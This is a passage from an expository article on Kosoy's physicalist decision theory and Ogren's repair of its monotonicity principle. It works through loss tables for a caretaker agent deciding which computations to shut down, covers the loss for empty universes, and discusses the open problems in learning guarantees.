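| Programs that must run | Designer's loss | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The caretaker now acts on the designer's numbers in every row, so it shuts the building down if only the red room is in use and leaves both rooms closed if the building is dark.

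The repair also changes decisions that don't involve an empty building. Suppose both rooms are in use and the caretaker can close only the red one. Closing it reduces the loss from 0.6 to 0.1 under the conservative version, but leaves it at 0.6 under the liberal version, because the caretaker has to assume that Red may still be running somewhere.

### What a narrower belief can add

Ogren's example, mentioned earlier, shows the drawback of the repair. It has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state x. The table shows which pairs (γ, α) each version allows before and after the agent learns that universe 1 is correct.

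| What the agent knows | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}), (1, {1}), (2, {2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Universe 1 is correct | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Once the agent knows that 1 is correct, (1, {1, 2}) fails the test, because replacing 1 with 2 gives (2, x), which the agent has ruled out. The only remaining pair is (1, {1}), which the conservative version had excluded. If this pair has a higher loss than the two it replaces, the agent's expected loss rises, so its first calculation didn't give an upper bound.

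The agent knew nothing about physics or computation at the start, so it should not have been certain that the two had no connection. A defender could say that the world itself has changed, because the agent's memory now depends on the fact it has learned, but this doesn't justify the agent's initial certainty.

The caretaker could reduce the problem by spreading its belief over several hypotheses. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to a description in which the dark building contains nothing else, and 0.01 to one in which a hidden wire carries Red's output. Shutting the building down, which itself adds 0.01, then has an expected loss of

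0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.514.

This is still far below 0.9, so the caretaker shuts the red room down. It would leave the room running only if the probability of the wire were above 97.5 per cent. If the caretaker instead left both possibilities open within one hypothesis, without assigning them probabilities, it would plan for the wire, and its loss for shutting down would be 0.91, as in the original theory. The caretaker must therefore assign a probability to the building not really being empty in order to prefer an empty building to a miserable one.

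The agent may not be able to learn that number from evidence. Kosoy thinks that even in the new version an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, and that this limits the guarantees anyone could prove about the agent's losses. Whether an agent prefers the empty universe may then depend largely on its initial beliefs.

Some earlier results may also need new proofs. Kosoy described to Filan an application to quantum mechanics in which the universe measures everything that can be measured. Each measurement has its usual probabilities, but nothing is known about how the results correlate. The agent plans for the worst correlations, which under the monotonicity principle are those that make the fewest computations run. If the agent wants some computations not to run, other correlations may be worse. Several of the proofs use the principle, and Ogren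 leaves the case without it to future research.

### Choices that the repair leaves to the designer

The repaired theory allows any loss for the empty universe and doesn't determine which one to choose. If the designer typed 0.05 instead of 0.5, the caretaker would shut down even a building where only the pleasant green room was in use, because its loss would fall from 0.1 to 0.06. The restriction that the repair removed kept such mistakes from making the caretaker want to empty the building, because under the liberal version shutting programs down never lowered the loss.

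The designer also has to choose more numbers than the table shows. The two programs give 32 possible pairs (γ, α), four of which describe empty universes. Other pairs describe universes that run neither program completely, such as the one with the engineer's notebook. The designer has to decide, without guidance from the theory, how bad it is to run part of a miserable program.

If a selfish agent has several copies, the designer may now average their losses, which the monotonicity principle didn't allow. A designer who does this must assign a separate loss to never existing, because there are then no copies to average over.

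Ogren considers the lack of a theory of learning the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved how close a physicalist agent comes to the lowest loss it could have achieved, and the new losses may make such a proof harder. An agent with a high loss for suffering has a reason not to simulate a suffering person in detail. Ogren counts this as an advantage, because the agent can instead use rules of thumb to narrow down what the person would do. But an agent that avoids too many computations can't experiment freely. Ogren suggests it may have to stop worrying about what it runs on one trusted computer.

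Kosoy, who has renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, takes a similar approach in her notes on learning. In her proposal, the agent first runs experiments on a simulator and then writes a program that acts in the world. Her definition of learning requires the gap between the agent's loss and the lowest loss it could have achieved to shrink as its computing resources grow. The definition ignores the side effects of the experiments, including any suffering in the simulations, because an agent that took them into account usually couldn't experiment enough. This defines success but doesn't show that any agent can achieve it.

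The permitted gap is proportional to the probability that the agent exists, so an agent that is unlikely to exist still has to choose well if it does. To make this work, Kosoy lets the loss depend on α but not on γ, because otherwise the choice of policy would matter even in universes where the agent doesn't exist. The four empty universes in the example therefore share a single loss, which the designer still has to choose.
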